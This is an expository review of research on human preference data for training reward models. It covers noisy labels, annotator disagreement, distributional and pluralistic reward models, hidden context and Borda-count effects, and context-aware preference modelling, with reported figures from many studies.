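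Their method, SelectiveRM, matches only a fraction of the data, ideally one minus the flip rate. A response whose rating conflicts with the predictions for similar texts is a poor match, so the method tends to leave it out, and it then has no effect on that training step. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that this assumes clean labels are more consistent across similar texts than noisy ones. The assumption fails for minority tastes, because the minority gives similar texts the opposite ratings.

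To test the method, the researchers reversed 20% of the training labels in three datasets and left the test labels unchanged. The mean squared error fell from 0.083 to 0.063 on HelpSteer, from 0.120 to 0.107 on UltraFeedback and from 0.089 to 0.057 on PKU-SafeRLHF. The best earlier methods achieved most of this reduction, with errors of 0.066, 0.108 and 0.062 respectively. The researchers then used the reward models to train Qwen2.5-7B and had another language model judge the safety of its answers. The share of safe answers rose from 72.7% to 74.5% on one set of adversarial prompts and from 21.7% to 26.8% on another.

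A simpler approach is to clean the dataset before training. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 ways to do this on four datasets. They trained Llama3-8B with DPO on each cleaned version and scored the model's answers with a separate reward model. The method with the highest average score on all four datasets used six public reward models and removed a pair when more than half preferred the recorded loser. It raised the average score from 6.00 to 7.29 on HH-RLHF and from 6.32 to 8.48 on PKU-SafeRLHF.

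Removing suspect pairs generally worked better than reversing their labels. On PKU-SafeRLHF, reversing the labels the committee flagged lowered the score to 3.18, about half the score from the uncleaned data. If most of the flagged labels had been flipped by mistake, reversing them should have helped.

Yeh and Li looked for the reason by reading 50 flagged and 50 retained pairs from HelpSteer2. Many of the flagged pairs had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting, a vague question or a request for product descriptions with no product data. Both responses to these prompts were generic or invented, and some of the flagged pairs were labeled correctly. Another result suggests that cleaning does more than remove wrong labels. One of the 13 methods ignored the labels and kept the 6,000 most complex prompts. The model trained on this subset had the best results on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF when a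 language model compared its answers with those of a model trained on the uncleaned data.

Yeh and Li's results only weakly support their conclusion that removing 20% to 30% of the data works best. They tried removing 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% with two methods on four datasets, and measured the outcome in two ways. The best result came from removing 20% or 30% in eight of the 16 combinations and from removing 10% or 40% in the other eight, the split expected by chance. They also acknowledge that, without verified labels, they can't measure how many wrong labels a method finds or how many correct ones it discards.

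### Labels that are plainly wrong

Some labels need correcting. Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, re-examined part of HH-RLHF by hand and described a conversation about ideas for dates. The user calls board games a great idea and asks whether there are "any others" to recommend. The losing response suggests other activities, including dancing, hiking and cooking together. The winning response praises board games and offers to design one. It is the worse answer even if the user meant other board games, because it doesn't name any.

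*PORT* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler case, in which one response names Canberra as the capital of Australia and the other names Sydney. If the record shows Sydney as the winner, the record is wrong, and no group of users is better served by the Sydney response. The same would be true in the heat pump example if the short answer claimed that heat pumps burn gas and 30 people had failed to notice. It would then be right to move the target from 70/30 to 100/0.

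A response that wrongly names Sydney as Australia's capital might also correctly say that Sydney is the country's largest city. Zhu and colleagues' method, PORT, therefore weights each token separately and reduces the weight where the model's probabilities suggest noise. Most other methods apply a single correction to the whole response.

The harm from wrong labels depends on the data. Xu and colleagues cite an earlier finding that a 10% increase in the flip rate can lower performance by 30%. But Im and Li (2025) proved in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* that a model's error can stay near zero as random flips increase, if the preferences are easy to tell apart and there are enough examples. Preferences that are harder to tell apart require far more examples.

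Random flips are also easier to correct than errors most annotators share. Hosking and Blunsom (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, varied the assertiveness of generated responses and found that this affected how many factual errors annotators perceived. If confident wording misleads most annotators about the same response, the majority label is wrong. Debiasing and symmetric losses would then reinforce the error, because both rely on the majority being right. FA-DPO could in principle reverse such a label, but only if its features revealed the problem, and they do not include assertiveness.

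### What the published noise rates measure

Pan and colleagues published the following estimates of noise in well-known datasets.

| Dataset | Source of labels | Estimated noise |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and a language model | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | A language model | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 38.97% |
| SHP | People | 47.77% |

The estimates come from Cleanlab, a program that flags a label when a trained model's predictions point clearly to a different one. For HH-RLHF, it flagged 125,334 of 321,600 examples as possible errors, which no person confirmed. The 321,600 examples are twice the 160,800 pairs in the dataset's training set, which suggests that the researchers labelled each response separately as good or bad. If so, a good response that lost to an even better one could count as noise. The figure for SHP is even harder to interpret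 as an error rate, because if 47.77% of its labels were random reversals, the dataset would contain almost no information about preferences.

Other estimates of label noise use different measures. On UltraFeedback, Cho and colleagues found that a separate reward model disagreed with 22.9% of the labels, nearly four times the share that Cleanlab flagged, but they don't claim that these labels are wrong. Im and Li repeat a figure of more than 25% for HH-RLHF and credit it to two papers. According to Yeh and Li, researchers in one of these papers trained reward models on the dataset and treated a label as possibly wrong if the recorded loser scored higher. Liang and colleagues cite seven papers for noise levels of 20% to 40%, but they count both incorrect and ambiguous preferences as noise.

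Some definitions count disagreement as noise. Im and Li distinguish mislabelled data, where labels are flipped at random, from uncertain data, where the chance of each label depends on the difference in true reward. Zhu and colleagues adopt both types and give the flip probability for uncertain data as 1 − σ(α × reward gap), where a lower α means more uncertainty. With α = 1 and the heat pump example's gap of 0.85, the flip probability is 0.3. All 30 votes for B are then noise by definition, even if those people would all make the same choice again. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) raises a different problem, that annotators' answers often express no real preference. Such answers have no true label for noise to flip.

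Im and Li also credit a paper by Yeh, Wang and colleagues, who had people re-read the data. They identified six sources of unreliable labels, only one of which is mislabelling. The others are subjective questions with too little context, annotators using different criteria, annotators using different thresholds for the same criterion, pairs in which both responses are harmful, and pairs in which both are irrelevant or inaccurate. In the last two cases, the original annotators had to pick a winner because the form had no option for "both are bad". Among the examples on which the re-readers often disagreed, Yeh and colleagues attribute 37% to different thresholds, 29% to different criteria and 28% to subjectivity.

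## Disagreement between annotators

An annotator who chooses the shorter of two explanations of heat pumps because they want a short one hasn't made an error, but noise correction would still discount that vote. Other researchers keep split votes in the data and train models to predict them.

### Errors and differences of opinion

Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, define noise as unwanted variation that hides an item's true label. They call disagreement "signal" when it arises because the task requires annotators to draw on their own beliefs and experience. For example, reasonable people will differ on whether a remark is sexist, which has no single right answer, but if they differ on how often a name appears in a document, someone has made an error. Annotators also make mistakes on subjective tasks, so Kraus and Kroll reject the view that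 every dissenting label is valid.

Pushing annotators to agree can make labels less useful. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of a UCLA project that classified television programmes by violence. The researchers pushed so hard for agreement that a show of funny home videos ended up in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. The labels were consistent, but few viewers would have agreed with them.

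Much of the early work on learning from disagreement dealt with offensive language. In 2021, Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran proposed training a model to predict each annotator's label instead of the majority label. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein argued in 2023 that the majority can be wrong about whether a text is offensive, because the people it targets may be a minority of the annotators. Their model predicts how members of the targeted group would rate the text.

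### How often annotators split

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied disagreement over chatbot responses in two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Both had several annotators per pair, but only their merged labels had been public. The original release of HelpSteer2 also left out examples with high disagreement, which Zhang and colleagues restored.

MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs. Four annotators compared the two responses in each pair, chose one or called a tie, and marked a preference as slight or significant. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five annotators rated both responses in each pair from 1 to 5 for helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues took the difference between an annotator's two ratings as that person's preference, counting a difference of 1 as slight and a larger one as significant.

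A pair counted as diverging if annotators preferred different responses, unless all their preferences were slight or ties. By this definition, annotators diverged on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

These shares alone don't show that people want different things. Suppose all four annotators of a pair would choose the same response on reflection, but each independently picks the wrong one 12% of the time. If there are no ties, about 40% of pairs will have a split vote. Mistakes are a less plausible explanation when annotators on both sides feel strongly. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it.

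### Ten causes of disagreement

Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset to find out why annotators disagreed, and sorted the causes into ten categories. The table shows the share of diverging pairs to which each cause applied.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt allows several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
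| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Views of what the model can do | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

The most common cause of disagreement is the one in the heat pump example. One MultiPref user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One response discussed the factors to consider in 356 words, and the other explained in 53 words that it depends on personal taste.

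In other pairs, the better response depends on what the user meant. A HelpSteer2 prompt told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response described itself as a robust and scalable server, while the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input. Both are reasonable readings. In another case, a user asked for ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government. One response refused and the other answered enthusiastically.

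Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotation errors. Their evidence suggests this, but less strongly than their wording implies. The "errors" in the table are faults in the responses, such as invented facts or garbled text. Some annotators may have missed them, and others may have noticed them but cared less. None of the ten categories covers a wrong click or a hurried reading, so the taxonomy can't measure how often those happened. Nearly any two responses also differ in length or format, so it's easy to attribute a disagreement to one of those differences even when an annotator's mistake caused it.

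The samples were also small. If the percentages come from 100 pairs per dataset, sampling error alone makes the 14% for errors in MultiPref compatible with anything from about 9% to 22%, and the 24% in HelpSteer2 with 17% to 33%. The causes also overlap, averaging about 1.6 per pair. Three of the researchers independently labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset, and their agreement on the exact set of causes was moderate, with a kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2 (0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

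All the annotators were fluent in English, and those for HelpSteer2 all lived in the United States. A more diverse group might disagree more often and for different reasons.

### How ordinary reward models score divided pairs

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether reward models respond to disagreement. They trained Bradley-Terry models and regression models based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and evaluated them on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. The regression models predict the 1-to-5 rating of each response. The researchers also gave the pairs to a language model judge, which could name a winner or declare a tie.

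The table shows how decisive the results were. The regression model in it learned from merged ratings.

| Annotators' votes | Regression model's score gap, HelpSteer2 | Judge named a winner, MultiPref | Judge named a winner, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed on a winner | 1.57 | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Agreed on a tie | 0.86 | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Diverged | 1.22 | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Diverged, with significant preferences both ways | 1.34 | 76.0% | 65.0% |

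When annotators strongly preferred opposite responses, the regression model's score gap was 85% as large as when they agreed on a winner. The judge named a winner slightly more often for these pairs than for pairs the annotators agreed on. A language model that learns from such scores gets nearly as much reward for an answer that only one side prefers as for an answer that everyone prefers.

Training on every vote instead of the majority label didn't help in this test, although in principle it should. Training the regression model on all ratings shrank the average gap between its scores for the two responses from 1.57 to 0.68 on pairs where annotators agreed on a preference, and from 0.86 to 0.34 on pairs they agreed were ties. The model scored responses closer together in general, but was no better at identifying disagreement.

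Zhang and colleagues measured how well reward models identify pairs that divide annotators, using AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that a test ranks a randomly chosen divided pair as more divided than a randomly chosen agreed one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. When they treated a small gap between a model's scores for the two responses as a sign of disagreement, every ordinary reward model had an AUROC between 0.40 and 0.49, slightly worse than guessing.

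A model that gives each response a single score cannot represent disagreement separately. A gap near zero between two scores can mean that all the annotators find the responses equally good, or that half strongly prefer one and half strongly prefer the other.

### Predicting a distribution of scores

The remedy that Zhang and colleagues propose is a reward model that predicts how annotators' opinions of a response are spread. It works in four steps:

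1. For each response, the model puts out a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The method treats an annotator's score as a random draw from the normal distribution with that mean and spread.
2. The difference between the scores of A and B then has mean μ_A − μ_B and variance σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B. The correlation ρ allows for the fact that an annotator tends to judge similar responses alike. During training, it depends on the share of annotators who called the pair a tie.
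3. Fixed cut-offs convert the difference into a label. A difference of less than 0.5 in either direction is a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 is a slight preference, and anything larger is a significant preference. The area under the curve between two cut-offs is the predicted share of annotators who choose that label.
4. Training adjusts the model to reduce the KL divergence, a measure of mismatch, between the predicted shares and the actual ones.

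Suppose A's mean score is 2 points higher than B's. If the standard deviation of the difference is 0.5, the model predicts that 84% of annotators significantly prefer A, nearly all the others slightly prefer it, and almost nobody chooses B. If it is 4, the model predicts that about 65% choose A, 27% choose B, and the rest call a tie. Excluding ties, that is close to the 70/30 vote on heat pumps. A regression model with one score per response would give a gap of 2 in both cases.

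For this kind of model, the 30 votes for B reduce A's average lead, as in ordinary training on all the votes, and also increase the predicted spread. The model can therefore learn from the losing response how much opinion varies, as well as which response is better on average.

The strength of each preference matters for learning how widely a response's scores spread. If the data record only winners and the scores are independent, the chance of A winning depends on (μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²), where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each response's score. Doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves this ratio unchanged, so the votes can't determine the size of the spread. Fixed cut-offs between slight and significant preferences remove this ambiguity. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) gives each response two extra yes-or-no labels, which record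 whether a quality score from another source passes a low and a high threshold. These labels also tie the model's scores to a fixed scale.

Zhang and colleagues compared their method with an earlier hidden-context method, which uses only the winning responses and treats the scores as independent. On MultiPref, the earlier method agreed with annotators' choices only 53.3% of the time.

They also tested a reward model that predicts what share of annotators will give a response each rating from 1 to 5. Training it requires individual ratings, so they could use only HelpSteer2. A response counts as divisive if the model predicts that ratings of 1 and 5 are both likely. In the table, accuracy is the share of annotators' choices that a model predicted correctly.

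| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all votes | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and spread | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Share of each rating | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

On each dataset, the best new model's AUROC was 0.16 higher than the better Bradley-Terry model's. The model that predicts a mean and a spread improved its AUROC without losing accuracy. But its AUROC of 0.615 means that, given one pair annotators agreed on and one they disagreed on, it ranks the agreed pair as more divided nearly four times in ten. The model that predicts the share of each rating may do better because it can represent two opposing groups of annotators, whereas a normal distribution has only one peak.

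Detecting divided pairs is also useful for evaluation. Zhang and colleagues applied the rating-share model to WildBench, a benchmark in which a language model judges answers to real users' prompts, and read the 50 prompts it rated most divisive. Responses to 21 of them split between complying and refusing, and the benchmark's judge preferred compliance every time. Eight prompts were ambiguous. For six of these, one of the tested models asked the user to clarify, and that response lost five times. Zhang and colleagues recommend removing divisive prompts from general benchmarks, because the judge penalizes reasonable responses.

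For training, they suggest removing divided pairs or handling them specially. Removal would stop a divided pair from teaching the model that A is simply better, but it would also discard the 30 votes for B. Keeping the pair and predicting its spread isn't enough either, because A still beats B if developers train the language model to maximize the mean score.

### Several reward functions instead of one

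*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2025) represents disagreement with a collection of reward functions, each of which can be used to train a different version of the language model. The goal is pairwise calibration, which means that for every pair of responses A and B, the share of reward functions that score A higher should match the share of annotators who prefer A. With ten equally weighted functions, seven would score the detailed answer about heat pumps higher and three would score the short one higher.

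A single reward function with a fixed ranking can't match a split vote among annotators. It ranks either A or B first, which implies that 100% or 0% of annotators prefer A, so its smallest possible squared error on a 70/30 vote is 0.3² = 0.09. Halpern and colleagues instead build a collection of reward functions one at a time, training each new one on the calibration error that remains. In their experiments, these collections had a lower average error than the theoretical minimum for any single fixed ranking.

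The method doesn't require data on who cast each vote or which groups the annotators belong to. But because it uses disagreement within each pair, it needs either more than one vote per pair, which most datasets lack, or some other estimate of how annotators would split.

### Where tastes are idiosyncratic

Three to five annotators give only a rough picture of how opinions are spread. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) used 50 open-ended prompts, such as a request to write a metaphor about time. They took 15 responses to each prompt and had 25 people rate every response from 1 to 5. They then compared the average ratings with scores from reward models, scores from language models acting as judges, and the probability that ordinary language models assign to the text.

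Across all 750 responses, the reward models' scores had a correlation of 0.33 with the average human ratings. This fell to 0.29 on the 120 responses with the most evenly spread ratings, and to 0.18 on the top 60. The correlation fell more steeply for the scores based on probability, from 0.36 overall to 0.17 on the top 120. For the judges, it fell only slightly, from 0.31 overall to 0.29 on the top 120 and 0.28 on the top 60.

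The result for reward models depends on how one measures disagreement. When Jiang and colleagues instead selected responses by the share of people who did not give the most common rating, the reward models' correlation stayed between 0.32 and 0.38. There is also a statistical reason to expect some decline, since widely spread ratings tend to average near the middle of the scale, and correlations are usually weaker over a narrow range. The comparison uses only average ratings, so it doesn't test whether a model can predict how much ratings vary.

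*Artificial Hivemind* is better known for claiming that language models give similar answers to open-ended prompts, even when different companies built them. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) dispute three parts of that argument.

The first is the paper's main example, in which metaphors about time fall into two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues labelled 2,150 of the original responses and found the river in 90.2% of them but weaving in only 3.3%. The remaining variety came from many uncommon metaphors. They acknowledge that this is still a high concentration on one idea.

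Schaeffer and colleagues also object to the baseline. Jiang and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, which have little in common. Schaeffer and colleagues instead used a baseline of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt. Between 20% and 32% of those pairs already exceeded a similarity of 0.8, the level the original paper treats as convergence. Part of the effect remained, since the original same-prompt pairs exceeded that level two to three times as often.

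The third dispute is over how to increase the variety of responses. Jiang and colleagues tried a sampling method, found that it made little difference, and called for changes to training. Schaeffer and colleagues answer that the failure of one sampling method doesn't rule out other measures that leave the model unchanged. In their tests, rewording the prompt increased the measured variety of responses, but the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly. They did not re-examine the human ratings or the comparison with reward models.

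## Rankings that depend on unrecorded context

Annotators with the same preferences can still split 70/30 when the prompt leaves out context. Suppose all 100 annotators would give the detailed answer about heat pumps to a student revising for an exam, and the short one to a shopper comparing models. The prompt doesn't mention who is asking, so each annotator has to guess. If 70 imagine the student and 30 imagine the shopper, the detailed answer wins 70 to 30.

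Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, define hidden context as any information that affects annotators' choices but is not an input to the reward model. Examples include the purpose of a request, its audience and the instructions that annotators received. The annotator's identity also counts, so disagreement between people is formally one kind of hidden context. Random slips fit the definition too, as an unseen variable that affects each judgment.

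It is still useful to distinguish disagreement between people from missing context. People who disagree rank the same two responses differently in the same situation, whereas a ranking that depends on an unrecorded purpose or audience changes with the situation even when the same person makes it. A developer can record the missing context or ask about it without knowing anything about the annotator's tastes.

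The economist Amartya Sen called a value judgment "basic" if it is supposed to apply in all conceivable circumstances, and "non-basic" otherwise. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, argue that annotators make non-basic judgments when they rank many preference pairs, perhaps most. The better answer to a medical question, for example, may depend on whether the reader is a doctor.

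### What a reward model learns without the context

In Siththaranjan and colleagues' formal model, a response a has a utility u(a, z) that depends on the hidden context z. Contexts occur at random, with some more common than others. The chance that a beats b is then

P(a beats b) = P[u(a, z) > u(b, z)] + ½ P[u(a, z) = u(b, z)]

In the heat pump example, z is "student" with probability 0.7 and "shopper" with probability 0.3. The reward model has to give each response a single score without receiving z as input.

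Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that training with the Bradley-Terry model ranks responses by their average chance of beating the alternatives, which voting theory calls the Borda count. The proof starts from the optimum, where the slope of the loss is zero. For each response, this slope is the sum of its predicted chances of winning minus the sum of its actual ones, so the two sums must be equal. Since a higher score always means a higher predicted sum, the response with the higher Borda count must have the higher score.

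The result is older than language models. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the underlying equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo and note that Bradley and Terry rediscovered it. They also explain that the result assumes unlimited comparisons and a model that can give each response any score. Real reward models meet neither condition, so they only approximate the Borda ranking.

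The Borda count always agrees with the majority when there are two responses, but it may not when there are more. Suppose the dataset also contains C and D, two more short answers about heat pumps. The 70 people who want detail rank the answers A, B, C, D, and the 30 who want brevity rank them B, C, D, A. The table shows each response's average chance of beating the others if annotators compare every pair equally often.

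| Responses in the dataset | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 70% | 30% |
| A, B and C | 70% | 65% |
| A, B, C and D | 70% | 77% |

B has the highest score when all four responses are included. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores predict that A beats B only 43% of the time, although 70% of people choose A over B. B comes first because nobody ranks it lower than second, while 30 people put A last. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda count favours broadly acceptable responses over polarizing ones, and a classic criticism is that this rewards blandness. The ranking also depends on which responses the developers happened to sample.

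The outcome changes again if developers reduce the votes to majority labels before training. Halpern and colleagues show that this produces the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win. A wins all three of its contests, so it ranks first, and the 30 people who want brevity don't affect the ranking.

### Votes do not measure need

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with an imaginary chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. The company asks customers whether they like information about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Most customers have high incomes and prefer other content, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less. This helps the majority slightly but badly hurts low-income students, who need the information to work out how to afford college.

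Some invented utilities make the problem concrete. Suppose 80% of users mildly prefer other content, which is worth 1 to them, while the grant information is worth 0. The remaining 20% badly need the grant information, which is worth 10 to them, while other content is worth 0. The average utilities are

other content: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8

grant information: 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.0

The grant information is better on average but loses the vote 80 to 20. A Bradley-Terry reward model trained on these votes scores it 1.39 below the other content.

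If the grant information were worth only 2 to low-income students, its average utility would be 0.4 and the other content would be the better choice, but the votes would be the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved more generally that no method that learns only from comparisons can always recover the ranking by average utility, even with unlimited data. Numerical ratings could recover it if they reflected people's true utilities on a common scale.

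The two rankings agree if, for example, hidden context shifts the utility of each response by an independent random amount drawn from the same, reasonably well-behaved distribution. The grant example violates this condition because the value of the grant information varies much more with income than the value of other content does.

Another of their results explains why strong needs have so little influence. The Borda count replaces each utility with a percentile, the share of responses that it matches or exceeds in the same context. If two students both rank the grant information first, the one for whom it is worth 10 has no more influence than the one for whom it is worth 2. Siththaranjan and colleagues don't conclude that average utility is always better, since catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. They also point out that the Borda count can reward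 annotators for misreporting their preferences.

The example is a borderline case between disagreement and missing context. Different students prefer different responses, but the split comes from one fact, their income. A high-income student whose family lost its income would want the grant information too. If the chatbot had access to a student's income, or asked about it, it could serve both groups without defaulting to the majority's preference.

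### Detecting that something is missing

Siththaranjan and colleagues' method, distributional preference learning, predicts a distribution of utilities for each response. Later models fitted to several annotators' labels do the same, but this method needs only one recorded winner per pair. One version predicts a mean and a spread, and the other predicts probabilities for a fixed set of utility values. A wide spread better fits a response that sometimes beats strong rivals and sometimes loses to weak ones.

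The first test of distributional preference learning used an artificial problem in which each response is a number between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, a response's utility equals its number. From 0.8 upwards, a hidden coin flip makes it worth either twice its number or nothing. The response 0.9 is therefore worth more on average than 0.7, but its Borda count is 0.5, while that of 0.7 is 0.8. Ordinary training produced scores that closely followed the Borda count. Distributional preference learning predicted a wide spread of utilities for the responses that depended on the coin.

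The main test used HH-RLHF, a dataset in which annotators judged half of the pairs by which response was more helpful and honest, and the other half by which was less harmful. Merging the halves hides which standard applied to each pair. The researchers measured the effect with r², the share of the variation in utility that the responses themselves explain. The method attributes the rest, 1 − r², to hidden context.

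| Training data | r², mean and spread | r², fixed set of values |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions detected the missing standard, since r² was lowest for the merged data. But a score of 0.53 indicates merged data in one version and a single standard in the other, so a developer who measured only one dataset wouldn't know whether its score was low. Random labelling errors also widen the predicted spread. The researchers found that judging responses by the low end of their predicted range made the reward model less likely to favour harmful answers to manipulative prompts.

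A wide spread can show a developer which responses to examine, but it doesn't identify the missing variable or show which response suits a particular situation.

### Preferences built to reverse

Pitis and colleagues instead make the context explicit. Their approach has two steps: identify the context, then judge the responses within it. They proved a bound on the error for a pair of responses:

error ≤ |Δ(c) − Δ̂(c)| + |Δ̂(c) − Δ̂(ĉ)|

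Here Δ is the true difference in utility between the responses, Δ̂ is the model's estimate of it, c is the true context and ĉ is the context the model infers. The term |Δ(c) − Δ̂(c)| is the error when the model is given the true context. The other term is the extra error from inferring the wrong context, and it is zero if the wrong context leads to the same estimate.

This approach works only if models use the context they receive. To test whether they do, Pitis and colleagues created the Reasonable Preference Reversal datasets, with more than 20,000 items. Each prompt has two responses and two contexts, and each response is preferred in one of the contexts. A model that ignores the context can therefore get only about half the items right.

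One prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The first response emphasizes nutrition and history, and the second emphasizes sales and supply chains. The first is preferred for a student writing for a nutrition class, and the second for a student entering a business competition. The context is either a scenario like these or a criterion, a short sentence about what the response should contain.

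Without context, the models that Pitis and colleagues tested scored between 49% and 52%. The table shows how some of them did with it.

| Judge | Accuracy with a criterion | Accuracy with a scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral reward model (7B) | 86.7% | 74.9% |
| The same model after training on reversal data | 98.5% | 96.2% |
| Llama 3 Instruct (70B) | 92.5% | 81.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.1% | 74.8% |
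| The researchers themselves, on 100 items each | 97.0% | 95.0% |

Scenarios were harder because the model had to infer which features mattered. Scores after training were near perfect partly because GPT-4 Turbo wrote both the training and test items, and Pitis and colleagues deliberately made them easy to judge once the context was known. The same training raised accuracy from 67.9% to 78.7% on another team's dataset.

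Models sometimes failed to follow even blunt instructions. Pitis and colleagues prompted them to find bad examples and give poor responses higher ratings, so a model that followed the prompt would rarely pick the response recorded as the winner. On one benchmark, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 Instruct picked it 86.5% of the time, compared with 30.9% for GPT-4 Turbo and 29.3% for the model trained on reversal data.

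### Whether newer models follow the context

In *Using Context Is Not Enough* (September 2026), Wang, Zhao and colleagues tested personalized reward models, which adapt their scores to a particular user. As context, they gave the model four of the user's earlier comparisons, with the winner and loser marked in each. They then swapped some of these labels and checked whether the model's prediction for a new pair changed.

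Swapping a label doesn't always imply that the user would choose differently on the new pair. Wang and colleagues therefore used simulated users with known rules, and kept a swap only if every simulated user consistent with the new history preferred the other response. On average, only 14.05% of the previously correct predictions changed, although the new history implied the opposite choice. An instruction to pay attention to the labels raised the share that changed from 6.83% to 8.98% on one dataset and lowered it from 20.82% to 8.17% on another.

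The models did make some use of the histories. For one of them, adding the histories raised accuracy on the training data from 48.44% to 97.06%, but its accuracy on new pairs was only 53.33%, so many of its correct predictions there must have been lucky. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models relied on shortcuts in the text of the earlier prompts and responses. The test shows that these models had barely learned to read a user's history, so it provides weaker evidence about models that can.

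Wang and colleagues address this by storing the comparisons in a small set of the model's weights. Each earlier pair shifts the weights in a direction set by the winner's internal representation minus the loser's, so swapping the labels reverses the shift. With this method, 77.81% of the predictions changed when they should have, and accuracy rose from 53.33% to 75.40%. The losing response in the history now lowers the scores of new responses that resemble it.

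Other evidence suggests that the original failure can be avoided. In *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, Hong, Tang and Wang (2026) trained a reward model to infer a standard from example comparisons in its input. When they reversed the examples so that the more harmful or dishonest response won, the model followed the reversed standard with up to 89% accuracy as the number of examples grew. When they reversed only a share of the examples, the model applied the reversed standard to roughly the same share of new pairs, with an average error of 7.6 percentage points at 64 examples.

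Differences in model size and the number of comparisons could explain much of the gap. Hong and colleagues used models with 3 and 4 billion parameters, while Wang and colleagues used models with 0.5 and 1 billion and showed them only four comparisons. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) offers another explanation, that binary labels contain too little information for a model to adapt to an unfamiliar person. In its experiments, adding people's response times solved the problem. Hong and colleagues' results show that binary labels can be enough, at least for broad standards such as harmlessness.

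The strongest models have trouble with context too, at least when they write their own answers. In *PairPref*, Lu, Wu and Zhang (2026) gave eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, a user's stored preference and a request, and changed only the situation, so that the preference should guide the answer in one situation but not in the other. When the models chose from four prepared replies, they got both situations right in 23.6% to 66.4% of the 1,227 cases. Their scores fell to between 3.6% and 18.3% when they wrote their own answers, mostly because they applied the preference in both situations.

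In one case, the user drinks only hand-poured single-origin coffee but has just enough credit for the self-serve urn. Claude Opus 5 advised skipping the urn and going to another shop later, and the language model judging the answers counted this as a failure. A user with such firm tastes might well have agreed with Claude. Lu and colleagues also excluded answers that offered one option for each situation, which can be sensible when the situation is unclear. The written-answer scores may therefore understate what the models can do.

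### The condition under which the loser would win

An ordinary record that A beat B holds only for the situation the annotator had in mind, but training applies it to the prompt in general. If the records include the context, one can rank A above B for a student and another can rank B above A for a shopper. DPO training on both records then lowers B's probability when the prompt mentions an exam and raises it when the prompt mentions a shop, so the model also learns the context in which the losing response would have won.

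That condition is hard to find because most datasets don't record it. Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 suggest contexts for 1,000 user choices from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. The model they trained predicted 77.2% of the choices without context. It predicted 78.1% with contexts that GPT-4 wrote from the prompt and the two responses, and 90.9% when GPT-4 was also given the user's choice.

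GPT-4 may have worked out what those users wanted, or it may have written descriptions that revealed which response won. Pitis and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which the context states which response is preferred. Predicting the winner is then trivial, but finding the context is as hard as writing the right answer.

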